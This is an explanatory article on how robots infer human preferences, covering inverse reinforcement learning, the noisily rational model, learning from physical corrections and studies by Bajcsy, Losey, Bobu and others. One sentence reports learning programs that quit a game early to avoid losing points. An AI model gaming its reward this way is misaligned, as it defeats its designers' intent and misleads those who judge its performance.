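# How robots learn what people want: reward and preference learning in human-robot interaction

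## Rewards, preferences and the model of a fallible teacher

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics concerned with machines that work beside people. One part of the field is reward learning, also called preference learning, in which a robot infers from a person's behaviour how they want a task done. The person may demonstrate the whole task, push the robot's arm, answer a question or reach for the off switch. Nearly all the methods combine a formula for what people might want with a model of how imperfectly their behaviour expresses it.

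In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, presented at the 2017 Conference on Robot Learning, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues described a robot arm that moves a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The arm carries the mug too high, and the person, knowing the mug would break if it slipped, pushes the arm down. A conventional controller yields to the push but returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as information, because someone who intervenes presumably disagrees with the robot about how to do the task.

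The path of the cup from cabinet to table is a trajectory, written ξ. A feature is a measurable aspect of it, such as the cup's height above the table or its clearance from other objects, and adding up each feature along the path gives a short list of totals, Φ(ξ). Feature weights, written θ, are numbers for how much each feature counts. A reward function scores the whole trajectory, in the simplest and commonest version as a weighted sum:

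R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

For example, suppose a low path has a height total of 2 and a clearance total of 5, while a high path has 4 and 6. A person who weights height at −1 and clearance at +1 gives the low path a reward of 3 and the high path 2. Someone more worried about knocking things over, with weights of −1 and +3, gives them 13 and 14 and so prefers the high path. Only θ differs between the two cases. If the robot knew θ, it could compute the policy (a rule for choosing its next movement from what it observes) that earns the highest total reward. But it has no direct access to θ, which *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes as internal to the person.

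### What people do, choose and accept

A robot has to infer θ from a person's behaviour, which can give conflicting evidence. Someone may lift the cup high out of habit when carrying it themselves, but pick the low path when shown two recordings of the arm. On a busy morning, the same person may let the arm carry the cup at a middling height without comment because that is good enough. A robot that confuses what a person does, what they choose when asked and what would satisfy them will learn the wrong weights.

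People do not always act the way they want a robot to act. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people tend to prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do. A car that learned from its owner's driving would miss this preference, however accurately it copied. Acceptance is harder to observe, because people usually do not react to behaviour they accept. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) distinguish behaviour that people desire from behaviour that they merely allow, and warn that even a correction may show only an acceptable way out of a bad situation.

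### Why learn a reward at all

Writing θ by hand rarely works, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) explain in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of highway driving. A driver trades speed against following distance, choice of lane, distance from the kerb and several other things. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe that they could state the weights. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right, but it may look right only where they tested it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe how raising the weight on efficiency can smooth a robot arm's motion in one setting and bring the arm too close to a person in another.

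A badly written reward function also leaves loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites learning programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Even a well-written reward function reflects how its designer, rather than the user, would like a cup carried. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues therefore expect that even robots with extensive prior training will need adjustment to the people they work with.

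A robot could also copy a demonstrator without learning a reward. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, a program learns to map each situation directly to the action the demonstrator took in it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that cloning needs only recorded demonstrations and no interaction with the environment. It also needs no hand-chosen features and no planner to search for the best trajectory.

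The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes learning a reward as asking why the demonstrator acted. The answer can remain useful when circumstances change. If somebody leaves a laptop in the way, the demonstrated cup path is useless, but weights on height and clearance still rank the remaining paths. Abbeel and Ng compared copying with reward inference in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares. Their copying program took the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before, and moved at random elsewhere. The program that inferred a reward came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations. The test favored this program because the expert's true reward was a weighted sum of the features it used. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that, when the true reward belongs to a suitably small class, a learner can match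 the demonstrator's reward even in cases where cloning the demonstrator is impossible. The advantage of learning a reward therefore depends heavily on whether the designer has the right features or the right class of rewards, and the case for copying gets stronger where that is doubtful.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds, usually by trial and error, a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem and its central difficulty, that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if every weight in the reward function is zero, all trajectories score zero, so whatever the person demonstrated is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed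 choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed policy outscores the alternatives by the largest margin.

Abbeel and Ng avoided the difficulty by not trying to find the true weights. Their procedure averages the expert's feature totals over the demonstrations and starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection and repeats. The loop ends when no choice of weights gives the expert more than a negligible lead. This works because the reward is linear in the features, so two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward under any θ. A policy that matches the expert's totals therefore does as well as the expert, even though the true reward is still unknown.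 The method reproduced five styles of simulated driving from two minutes of demonstration each, including one that involved hitting as many other cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng judged the match by eye because they had no true reward to score it against.

However, the reward weights are not guaranteed to be correct. A policy can match the expert's totals on one table even if the weights that produced it are wrong, and those weights may rank paths badly on the next table. This weakens the argument that rewards transfer better than copied actions.

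Matching totals leaves a further ambiguity, since many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same ones. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it with a principle from statistics: of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated totals, take the one that is otherwise least committed, meaning the one with the highest entropy. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

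P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·Φ) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and probability grows exponentially with reward. Fitting θ raises a feature's weight if people show more of that feature than the current weights predict, lowers it if they show less, and stops when the demonstrated and predicted totals match.

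Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records and 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. Given the start and destination of a new trip, the model's likeliest route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver actually drove. Predicting the fastest route covered 72.4%, and the best rival form of inverse reinforcement learning 77.7%, so most of the improvement came from learning a reward at all. The maximum-entropy form mainly improved the probabilities assigned to routes. On (geometric) average, it gave the drivers' real routes nearly three times the probability given by the only rival that could assign probabilities. That rival assigned probabilities junction by junction, which skews them. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, it gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, whereas the maximum-entropy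 model gives each a third.

### The noisily rational model

The same exponential can describe a person choosing among any options, whole trajectories or not. This is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model, and most of reward learning rests on it. If C is the set of options, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)), summed over every c′ in C.

The rationality parameter β is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options the formula reduces to one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

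P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R₁ − R₂)))

The low cup path has a reward of 3 and the high one a reward of 2. The person picks the low path 73% of the time at β = 1, 99% at β = 5 and 50% at β = 0. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The model's main claim about human fallibility is that people make more errors when the rewards are closer together, though not all real errors follow this pattern.

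The robot uses the formula backwards. Suppose it considers two kinds of owner equally likely, the one with weights (−1, +1) and the one with (−1, +3), and the owner picks the low path. At β = 1 the first kind would do that 73% of the time and the second 27%, so the robot's belief in the first kind rises from 50% to 73%. A second choice of the same sort takes it to 88%. Had the robot assumed β = 5, a single choice would have taken it past 99%, and at β = 0 it would have learned nothing. Setting β too high therefore makes a robot jump to conclusions from what may have been a slip. In the limit of infinite β every choice becomes a hard constraint, and one mistake by the person can strike the correct θ off the list for good. (β is also tangled up with the size of the weights. Doubling θ and halving β leaves every prediction as it was, so choices alone cannot separate a careless person with strong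 preferences from a careful one with mild preferences.)

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough. If we fix the average amount by which a person falls short of the best available reward and assume nothing else about how they choose, the maximum-entropy distribution is this exponential one, with a larger shortfall corresponding to a smaller β. The model is therefore a reasonable default when we know only how far short people fall on average, but it takes experiments to find out whether people actually choose this way.

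### Everything as a choice

Jeon and colleagues argued that a robot can interpret inputs as different as a demonstration, a push and a press of the off switch in the same way. It treats each as a reward-rational choice, meaning that the person picks from a set of options in the noisily rational way, often without thinking of it as a choice. To interpret a new kind of input, the designer has to specify the set of options and the robot trajectory that each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this link between options and trajectories the grounding.

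| What the person does | Options they chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two recordings | The two trajectories | The one picked |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The one shown |
| Pushes the arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
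| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the robot can interpret | All trajectories that fit the words, equally likely |
| Praises or scolds | Praise, or scolding | For praise, what the robot did; for scolding, what the person had expected |

The scheme lets a robot learn something about how to carry a cup even from being switched off. The person could have done nothing, and the arm would have finished its planned path. Pressing the switch therefore amounts to a comparison in which the person prefers the half-finished path, with the arm frozen where it stopped, to the complete one, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies. This is weak evidence, because the robot learns that its plan was worse than stopping but not which plan would have been better. The scheme also helps a robot interpret language. Taken literally, "Do not go into the water" permits a robot to stand still all day. A robot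 that considers what else the person might have said can infer that someone who wanted it to stand still would have told it to.

When all inputs are treated as evidence about the same reward, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each input depends only on the reward and not on the other inputs. It can also work out which kind of input to ask for next. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons better later for fine adjustment. A scripted teacher, a program that answered from a known reward function, supplied the input instead of people. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that methods that combine inputs in this way need either advance information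 about the tasks the person may have in mind or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory, which is awkward while someone is holding the robot's arm.

Robots can learn from a growing range of human input. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person can move things in the scene instead of moving the robot. Wang and Fitzgerald extract more information from ordinary corrections by using their timing. They built two kinds of comparison from 876 corrections by 120 people. The first ranks the corrected motion above the motion it replaced. The second assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse in the period before they intervened. The first kind was better for inferring the person's goal, and the second predicted corrections well.

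The weak point is the set of options the person chose from, which the robot usually has to guess. Adding a third path, also worth 2, to the two cup paths lowers the share of choices going to the best one from 73% to 58% at β = 1, so the same choice counts as different evidence. A person in a wheelchair may demonstrate a low path because they cannot reach the high one. A robot that assumes they can will mistake that limit for a dislike of height. Jeon and colleagues concede that with a wrong model of the person, a robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

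## Physical corrections as evidence of what a person wants

When a person pushes a robot arm that is carrying their cup, most controllers treat the push as a disturbance. The usual method is impedance control, which the engineer Neville Hogan proposed in 1985. It makes the arm behave as though a spring and a shock absorber tied it to a point moving along the planned path. In the version that Losey and colleagues used, the motors apply

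torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned speed − actual speed)

where K is the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damping. With a low K the arm gives way easily, which makes contact safer. But the spring keeps pulling towards the plan, which is why the arm goes back to it after a push. Some robots instead stop when someone pushes them, go limp or change their speed along the path, but they too resume the old plan afterwards.

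A robot that treats pushes as disturbances in effect sets β to zero in the noisily rational model, so it learns nothing from them. The argument for treating a push as a message about the objective, as Bajcsy and colleagues do, needs five premises:

1. The person pushes on purpose, because the robot is doing something they think is wrong.
2. The push makes the robot's behaviour better by the person's own standards, though not necessarily as good as it could be.
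3. The robot's features include whatever the person cares about.
4. The push changes only the features that the person means to change.
5. Each push is independent of the others, given what the person wants.

If all five are true, any difference between the robot's plan and the corrected plan reflects the person's feature weights. The person only has to improve on the robot's plan, not demonstrate the task well.

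Real people push less consistently than the argument requires. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise an arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of the 64 trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest. The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot too much and the incompetent one too little. In fact, participants tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent robot needed, and were more prone to give the competent one corrections that it did not need. These errors have different effects on a robot that learns only from pushes. A missing push leaves the weights as they were, but an unnecessary one can shift weights that were already right. (The arm in this study only pretended to learn, so the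 results show how people push and not how much the errors would harm a real learner.)

### The objective as a hidden state

Bajcsy and colleagues start from a reward for each moment of the task:

r = θ·φ − λ‖u_H‖²

Here φ lists the features at that moment, u_H is the push (measured as the torques it produces at the arm's joints) and λ is a positive constant. The last term penalizes human effort, because the person would rather not have to push at all. Earlier methods relied on the untested assumption that people trade effort against precision. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that corrections involving more physical effort were more precise.

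Because only the person knows θ, Bajcsy and colleagues treat it as a hidden part of the state, alongside the positions and speeds of the joints, which the robot can measure. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent has to act while inferring part of the state from indirect observations. The observations here are the pushes, and the noisily rational model links them to θ:

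P(u_H | θ) ∝ exp(Q(u_R + u_H; θ))

Q is the total reward that would follow if the push and the robot's torque u_R acted together now and the robot behaved optimally afterward.

Solving the POMDP would give the best possible response to every push, but the robot needs an answer while the person's hand is still on the arm, and nobody can solve it that fast. For an arm with seven joints, the state includes seven positions and seven speeds, all continuous, plus an unknown weight for each feature. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not produce exact answers within a second even for a toy problem with four state dimensions.

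The method therefore simplifies the problem. The robot plans as if it will learn the true θ at the next moment, which separates learning from acting because the robot has no reason to experiment to find θ. It also plans as if nobody will push it again, so it never relies on a person to move it. It keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value. It computes the whole trajectory with the highest reward under that estimate, follows it with impedance control, and computes a new one whenever the estimate changes.

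### From a push to new weights

Calculating Q for every θ would take too long, so the robot converts the push into a complete trajectory that the person might have intended:

ξ_intended = ξ_planned + μA⁻¹U

U contains the push at the present moment and zeros at all other times. The number μ sets how far a given push bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly while its two ends stay fixed. Without A, only the point under the person's hand would move, leaving a spike in the path.

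The intended trajectory is only a guess, because someone who pulls the arm down may want the cup low for the whole journey or only while it passes over a hard floor, and the formula bends the trajectory the same way in both cases. Losey and colleagues add that preferences about timing, such as wanting the arm to slow down, would need a different way to infer what the person intended.

The robot next assumes that people tend to intend trajectories that have a high reward and stay close to the plan:

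P(ξ_intended | θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_intended) − λ‖ξ_intended − ξ_planned‖²)

An approximation around the planned trajectory replaces the usual total over all possible trajectories with exp(θ·Φ(ξ_planned)), so that only the difference between the two trajectories matters. The method also assumes that the true θ probably lies near the robot's initial estimate θ₀, with a bell-shaped distribution of variance α. After taking logarithms, the best estimate is the θ that maximises

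θ·Σ(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. The effort penalty has dropped out because it does not depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + αΣ(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)), which the robot can compute one push at a time:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

This is the all-at-once update rule, so called because a single push can change every weight. If the push increases a feature along the path, the weight on that feature rises, and if the push reduces the feature, the weight falls. The learning rate α determines by how much. (Coactive learning, in which people improve a robot's proposals between attempts, uses an update of the same form.)

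Suppose a person pulls the arm down to bring the cup nearer the table. Closeness to the table rises from 0.20 to 0.60, but the pull also tips the cup, and uprightness falls from 0.90 to 0.70. With α = 0.5, the changes are

closeness weight: 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.20) = +0.20
uprightness weight: 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.10

The robot will now carry the cup lower, as the person wanted, but it will also put less weight on keeping the cup upright. The rule treats both changes the same way, so the person may need to push again to undo the accidental one. Side effects like this are hard to avoid. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* points out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Because of such side effects, Losey and colleagues also tried updating only the feature that changed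 most.

### Why not just bend the path?

A simpler robot could adopt the intended trajectory as its new plan without learning any weights. Losey and colleagues compared this approach with learning the weights in a simulation where the planned path passed over a laptop. The simpler robot made only local changes to the path, which added up slowly over repeated pushes. The learning robot changed the weight on avoiding the laptop and replanned the whole path, so after four corrections it avoided the laptop without further help.

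Learned weights are especially useful when the robot will face similar situations later. If an arm has to pass two obstacles and someone pushes it away from the first, a robot that only bends its path will still pass about as close to the second, but one that learns to put more weight on clearance will keep away from both. This assumes that the person's reason for pushing applies to both obstacles, and it may not if the first is a vase and the second is a cushion.

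The benefit also depends on how much of the task remains. The data behind *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) include 3,585 corrections by 120 people, and the first correction came early in some of the arm's motions and late in others. Weights updated after a late push can do little for the current task. They could help with the next one, but Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should carry them over.

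The approximations lost little reward in the one case where Losey and colleagues could check them. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for a slower one that kept a full set of probabilities. However, the robot moved in a plane and θ had only two possible values. The slower method also assumed that θ would become known at the next moment, so the test does not show how much reward a robot loses by never experimenting to learn θ.

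### Learning against impedance control

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with ten people. In three tasks, the arm carried a cup while following a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, hold it too high above the table or pass it over a laptop. The experimenters showed participants the arm's original and ideal paths, and asked them to produce the ideal behaviour with as little pushing as possible. After a practice task, each participant attempted every task twice with the learning robot and twice with an impedance-controlled robot, which ran the same software with its weights frozen.

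Participants exerted less force on the learning robot in all three tasks and spent less of each 15-second run touching it. The task cost, which measured how far the relevant feature was from its ideal value, was also lower. All these differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). The participants then rated both robots on a seven-point scale, on which higher scores for the first three items are better:

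| Survey item | Impedance control | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It needed little effort from me | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| It collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its response was surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

The learning robot did much better on everything except predictability. An impedance-controlled arm always springs back to the same path, but a learning arm switches to a new one, which the person has to work out. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the learning robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". People did marginally better on their second attempt with impedance control but not with learning, so impedance control may be easier to get used to.

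The design did make the robot easier to predict in one way, by having it always replan from the start of the task rather than from wherever the person was holding the arm. Losey and colleagues explain that this keeps some resistance in the arm, so people can feel where it is heading and judge whether it needs another push.

The comparison is a weak test, because the impedance-controlled robot could not improve however well people pushed it. Each task also had only one unknown weight, so a push could not corrupt a second one, which was the problem in the tilted-cup example. All ten participants had technical backgrounds and came from one university's community. Because the experimenters chose the objective that participants taught, they had a known answer to score the robot against, but the study therefore measured only how well people can convey a goal they have just seen. Participants' own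 wishes might have been vaguer, or might have changed as they watched the arm.

The update rule also compares only the feature totals of two paths, so it loses information about where along the path the person changed something. Wang and Fitzgerald used their 876 corrections to infer where people wanted an object placed. They compared the corrected and planned motions both as wholes and at 30 matched points. The error, which measures how far the robot's beliefs were from the right answer, was 0.70 when they compared whole motions and 0.07 when they compared matched points. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of features, the error was above 1.5 with either comparison. These results suggest that real corrections contain a good deal of information that a weighted sum of feature totals misses, although finding a target location is a different problem from learning how to carry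 a cup, and no robot acted on the results.

### Pushes that make sense only together

The assumption that corrections are independent fails when a person cannot fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk et al., 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The person can correct only one arm at a time, so they push the first arm away from the wet area, which squeezes the bag, and then move the second arm to restore the bag's shape. Taken on its own, the first push is evidence that the person does not mind crushing the groceries.

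A robot could wait until the end and compare the final path with the original one, but by then it is too late to improve the current task. The final path may also be misleading, with the right clearance in some places and the right bag shape in others. Li and colleagues instead score the whole series of pushes so far. If K pushes have bent the path successively into ξ₁, …, ξ_K, the score for a candidate θ is

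D(θ) = Σ ρ^(K−k) R(ξₖ; θ) − γ Σ ‖aₖ‖²

The first sum adds up the rewards of the paths after each push, with the factor ρ reducing the influence of older ones. The second sum is the effort that went into the pushes aₖ, and γ sets how much effort counts. The intermediate paths matter because people are unwilling to cause a disaster on the way to a good result. The robot then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that a person who wanted θ could have achieved with K pushes:

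P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

A candidate θ is therefore likely if the person's pushes were close to the best that someone with those preferences could have made. For someone who cares about the bag's shape, squeezing it slightly and then repairing it with a second push is about the best they can do with one arm at a time. Someone who didn't care about the shape would have had no reason to make the second push.

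Finding D* is slow because it requires choosing both when and how to push. Li and colleagues compute it in advance for a set of candidate θs by sampling random times and optimising the pushes at those times. During the task, the robot only has to look up the values.

Nine people tried to correct two real robot arms carrying a bag, five times each, while the robot chose among three candidate values of θ. It identified the right one 82% of the time when it reasoned over the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent. Treating them as independent was therefore no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. In some cases the robot's estimate started out well and got worse as more pushes arrived.

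The sequence of corrections matters less in simpler tasks. Li and colleagues also had 15 people steer simulated robots in a web browser. When people steered a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, because they could correct nearly everything. The final path was much less informative when they steered two robots that had to stay in formation. The method also succeeded with the grocery bag when it had only three candidates for θ to distinguish, and each additional candidate needs its own slow calculation in advance.

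### Uncertainty and overshooting

The all-at-once rule keeps no record of how sure the robot is. A given change in features moves the weights by the same amount whether it comes from the first push or the fiftieth. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replaced the fixed learning rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The update becomes

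θ ← θ + G(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

where the gain G is a matrix that the robot recalculates after every correction. It depends on how uncertain each weight is, how noisy the corrections are and how strongly the features respond to the weights. Take a single unchanging weight with a variance of 1, corrections with a noise variance of 1, and a feature that changes one for one with the weight. The gain is then 0.50 for the first correction, 0.33 for the second and 0.25 for the third, so later corrections move the estimate less.

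Suppose a person pushes the arm away from a laptop and, because a table is nearby, away from the table too. A robot using the fixed-rate rule will then avoid both. A robot that tracks uncertainty can be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. While the person is still teaching, it can start the next run from a position that takes it near the table, where a correction would be most informative. Once nobody is there to correct it, it can plan for the worst of several plausible values of θ and avoid the table.

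Losey and O'Malley tested these ideas only in simulation, using 48 arrangements of the laptop, table and starting point. The filter learned faster than the fixed-rate rule, and choosing informative arrangements helped most when the robot already understood one weight well but not the other. The filter assumes that the person aims for the best possible path and misses it by random noise, while the fixed-rate rule assumes only that the correction improves the path. The simulated person broke the filter's stronger assumption by moving just the worst point on the path towards where it should be, but the filter still did better.

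People who push too hard create a different problem. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, give the example of someone who overcorrects an arm carrying a cup near a pitcher of water. The robot's estimate overshoots, the person corrects it again, and the robot alternates between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it. To analyse this, Mehta and colleagues treat learning as a dynamical system in which θ moves after each push and ought to settle at its true value θ*. If e = θ* − θ is the current error and s is the step that the robot takes, the error shrinks when

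‖s‖² < 2e·s

The step therefore has to point roughly towards the true weights without being too long. If the true weight is 1.0 and the estimate is 0.6, any step between 0 and +0.8 helps, while a step of +1.0 leaves the estimate further off. The pushes that satisfy this condition form a basin of attraction, which the method is designed to enlarge.

The method uses a neural network to adjust each step of the robot's learning. The network is trained on simulated people. Their preferences come from the designer's guess about what users are likely to want, and their pushes contain random errors. As a result, a wider range of pushes leads the robot to the same likely preference.

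In a study with 12 people and three cup-carrying tasks, participants spent less time correcting the arm and achieved lower regret with this method than with two earlier rules meant to filter out accidental pushes. They also found the robot more intuitive to teach. However, the designer's guess already covered two of the three tasks. In simulations where the guess was wrong, the method did no better than the simpler rules. Too strong an adjustment by the method could even stop people from teaching preferences the designer had not foreseen, so Mehta and colleagues capped it at the size of the original step.

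## Corrections that mislead the robot

In the earlier example, a person pulled the cup towards the table and accidentally tipped it. Using the all-at-once rule, the robot learned from both changes.

### One feature at a time

The remedy proposed by Losey and colleagues is to assume that each push is meant to change only one feature. Let Jᵢ be the direction in which the feature totals of the robot's best path would move if weight i changed slightly. A push aimed at weight i should change the features in roughly that direction, so the robot looks for the i with the largest value of

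|Jᵢ · (Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))|

Calculating Jᵢ takes too long to do while someone is pushing the robot. Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, so the robot can pick the feature that changed most. This comparison makes sense only if the features share a scale, so they normalise the features first. In the cup example, closeness changed by 0.40 and uprightness by 0.20. The robot raises the closeness weight by 0.20, as before, and leaves the uprightness weight alone. The next push can change a different weight, so a person can still correct several features during one task.

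Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules using a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table and did not care how close it came to their body. When this person pushed perfectly, the rules did equally well. The researchers then added random errors to the pushes, biased towards pulling the cup closer to the person. With these errors, the person had to correct the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56 timesteps on average and the all-at-once robot in 5.24, partly to undo what the all-at-once robot had wrongly learned about distance from their body.

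The results were more mixed when 12 people corrected a real arm. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features needed correcting, one-at-a-time learning learned more accurate weights and came closer to the ideal on both features. When only the height was wrong, one-at-a-time learning was better at leaving the angle alone, but all-at-once learning estimated the height feature better (p < 0.001), possibly because a push meant to lower the cup sometimes tips it more than it lowers it. The one-at-a-time rule then learns from the change in angle and ignores the change in height that the person intended.

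In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo its mistakes. However, participants did not push with significantly less force or for significantly less time. The experimenters had told them which rule the robot was using, and the robot had only three features, all easy to understand. Losey and colleagues leave open how well one-at-a-time learning would work with a longer list of less intuitive features.

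### When no known feature explains the push

Learning one feature at a time does not help if the feature the person cares about is missing from the robot's list. Suppose the list includes the cup's height above the table but not its angle. Someone who turns the cup upright will probably also raise or lower it a little, and the robot will conclude that they care about height. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, recorded pushes from 12 people to measure this side effect. When people tried to correct a feature that was missing from the list, their pushes also changed the listed features enough to mislead the robot.

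Bobu and colleagues' solution is to have the robot estimate β, the rationality parameter, instead of treating it as fixed. If the robot's features cover what the person cares about, some θ should make the person's behaviour look close to optimal, which means a high β. If the behaviour looks careless under every θ, the features probably leave out something the person cares about. They call the estimated β the robot's situational confidence.

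When the person gives a full demonstration, the robot has time to calculate a probability for each combination of θ and β. Bobu and colleagues used 19 values of θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table, the most probable combination was the correct θ with the highest β. Another demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the robot's features. After that demonstration, the probability was spread almost evenly over every θ at the lowest values of β.

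This calculation is too slow for pushes, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot works out u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push u_H, and estimates

β = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints) and λ is the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, wasting little effort. If they want it upright, any lowering is a by-product, and a robot that only models height will treat most of their effort as wasted. For example, with λ = 1 and a smallest possible push of size 4, a push of size 4.1 gives a β of 4.3, and a push of size 5 gives 0.39.

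The robot then needs to convert β into a probability p that its features explain the push. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this step with the recorded pushes, since they knew what each person had been trying to correct. The update becomes

θ ← θ + αp(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

If p is 1, the update matches the all-at-once rule, and if p is 0, the robot ignores the push. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, a change of 0.40 in a feature moves its weight by 0.02, compared with 0.20 under the all-at-once rule.

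Twelve people then tested the method on a real arm that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. Estimating β made no significant difference to regret in the half of the tasks where the robot's features included the one that needed correcting. In the other half, it reduced regret (p = 0.001) and made the weights change less. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push to correct the cup's angle will still carry it at the wrong angle.

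According to Bobu and colleagues, perhaps the biggest limitation is that a missing feature can look like slight noise. If the robot considers a wide range of reward functions, any single push will probably fit at least one of them fairly well. The robot may need many varied corrections to tell that no single reward function fits them all.

Correlated features can also lead the method to infer the wrong preference. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping the cup away from their body, and some of the paths happened to avoid a laptop too. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the body, so it confidently inferred from one such path that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

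The robot can also make the opposite mistake. Its table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal path dropped the cup to table height immediately and kept it there. People lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural to them, so a single demonstration looked careless even though the robot had the right feature. The robot identified the feature clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations. A low β can also mean that the noisily rational model fits the person poorly, and the method cannot distinguish this from a missing feature.

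### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot detects that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. It could request demonstrations of the task and learn a reward directly from the positions of its joints and nearby objects. But a demonstration reflects everything the person cares about at once, so the robot has to work out what matters and how much from the same data. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method, FERL, that separates the two problems. When the estimated β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, the person places the robot's gripper above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then does the same from other heights and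 in other directions.

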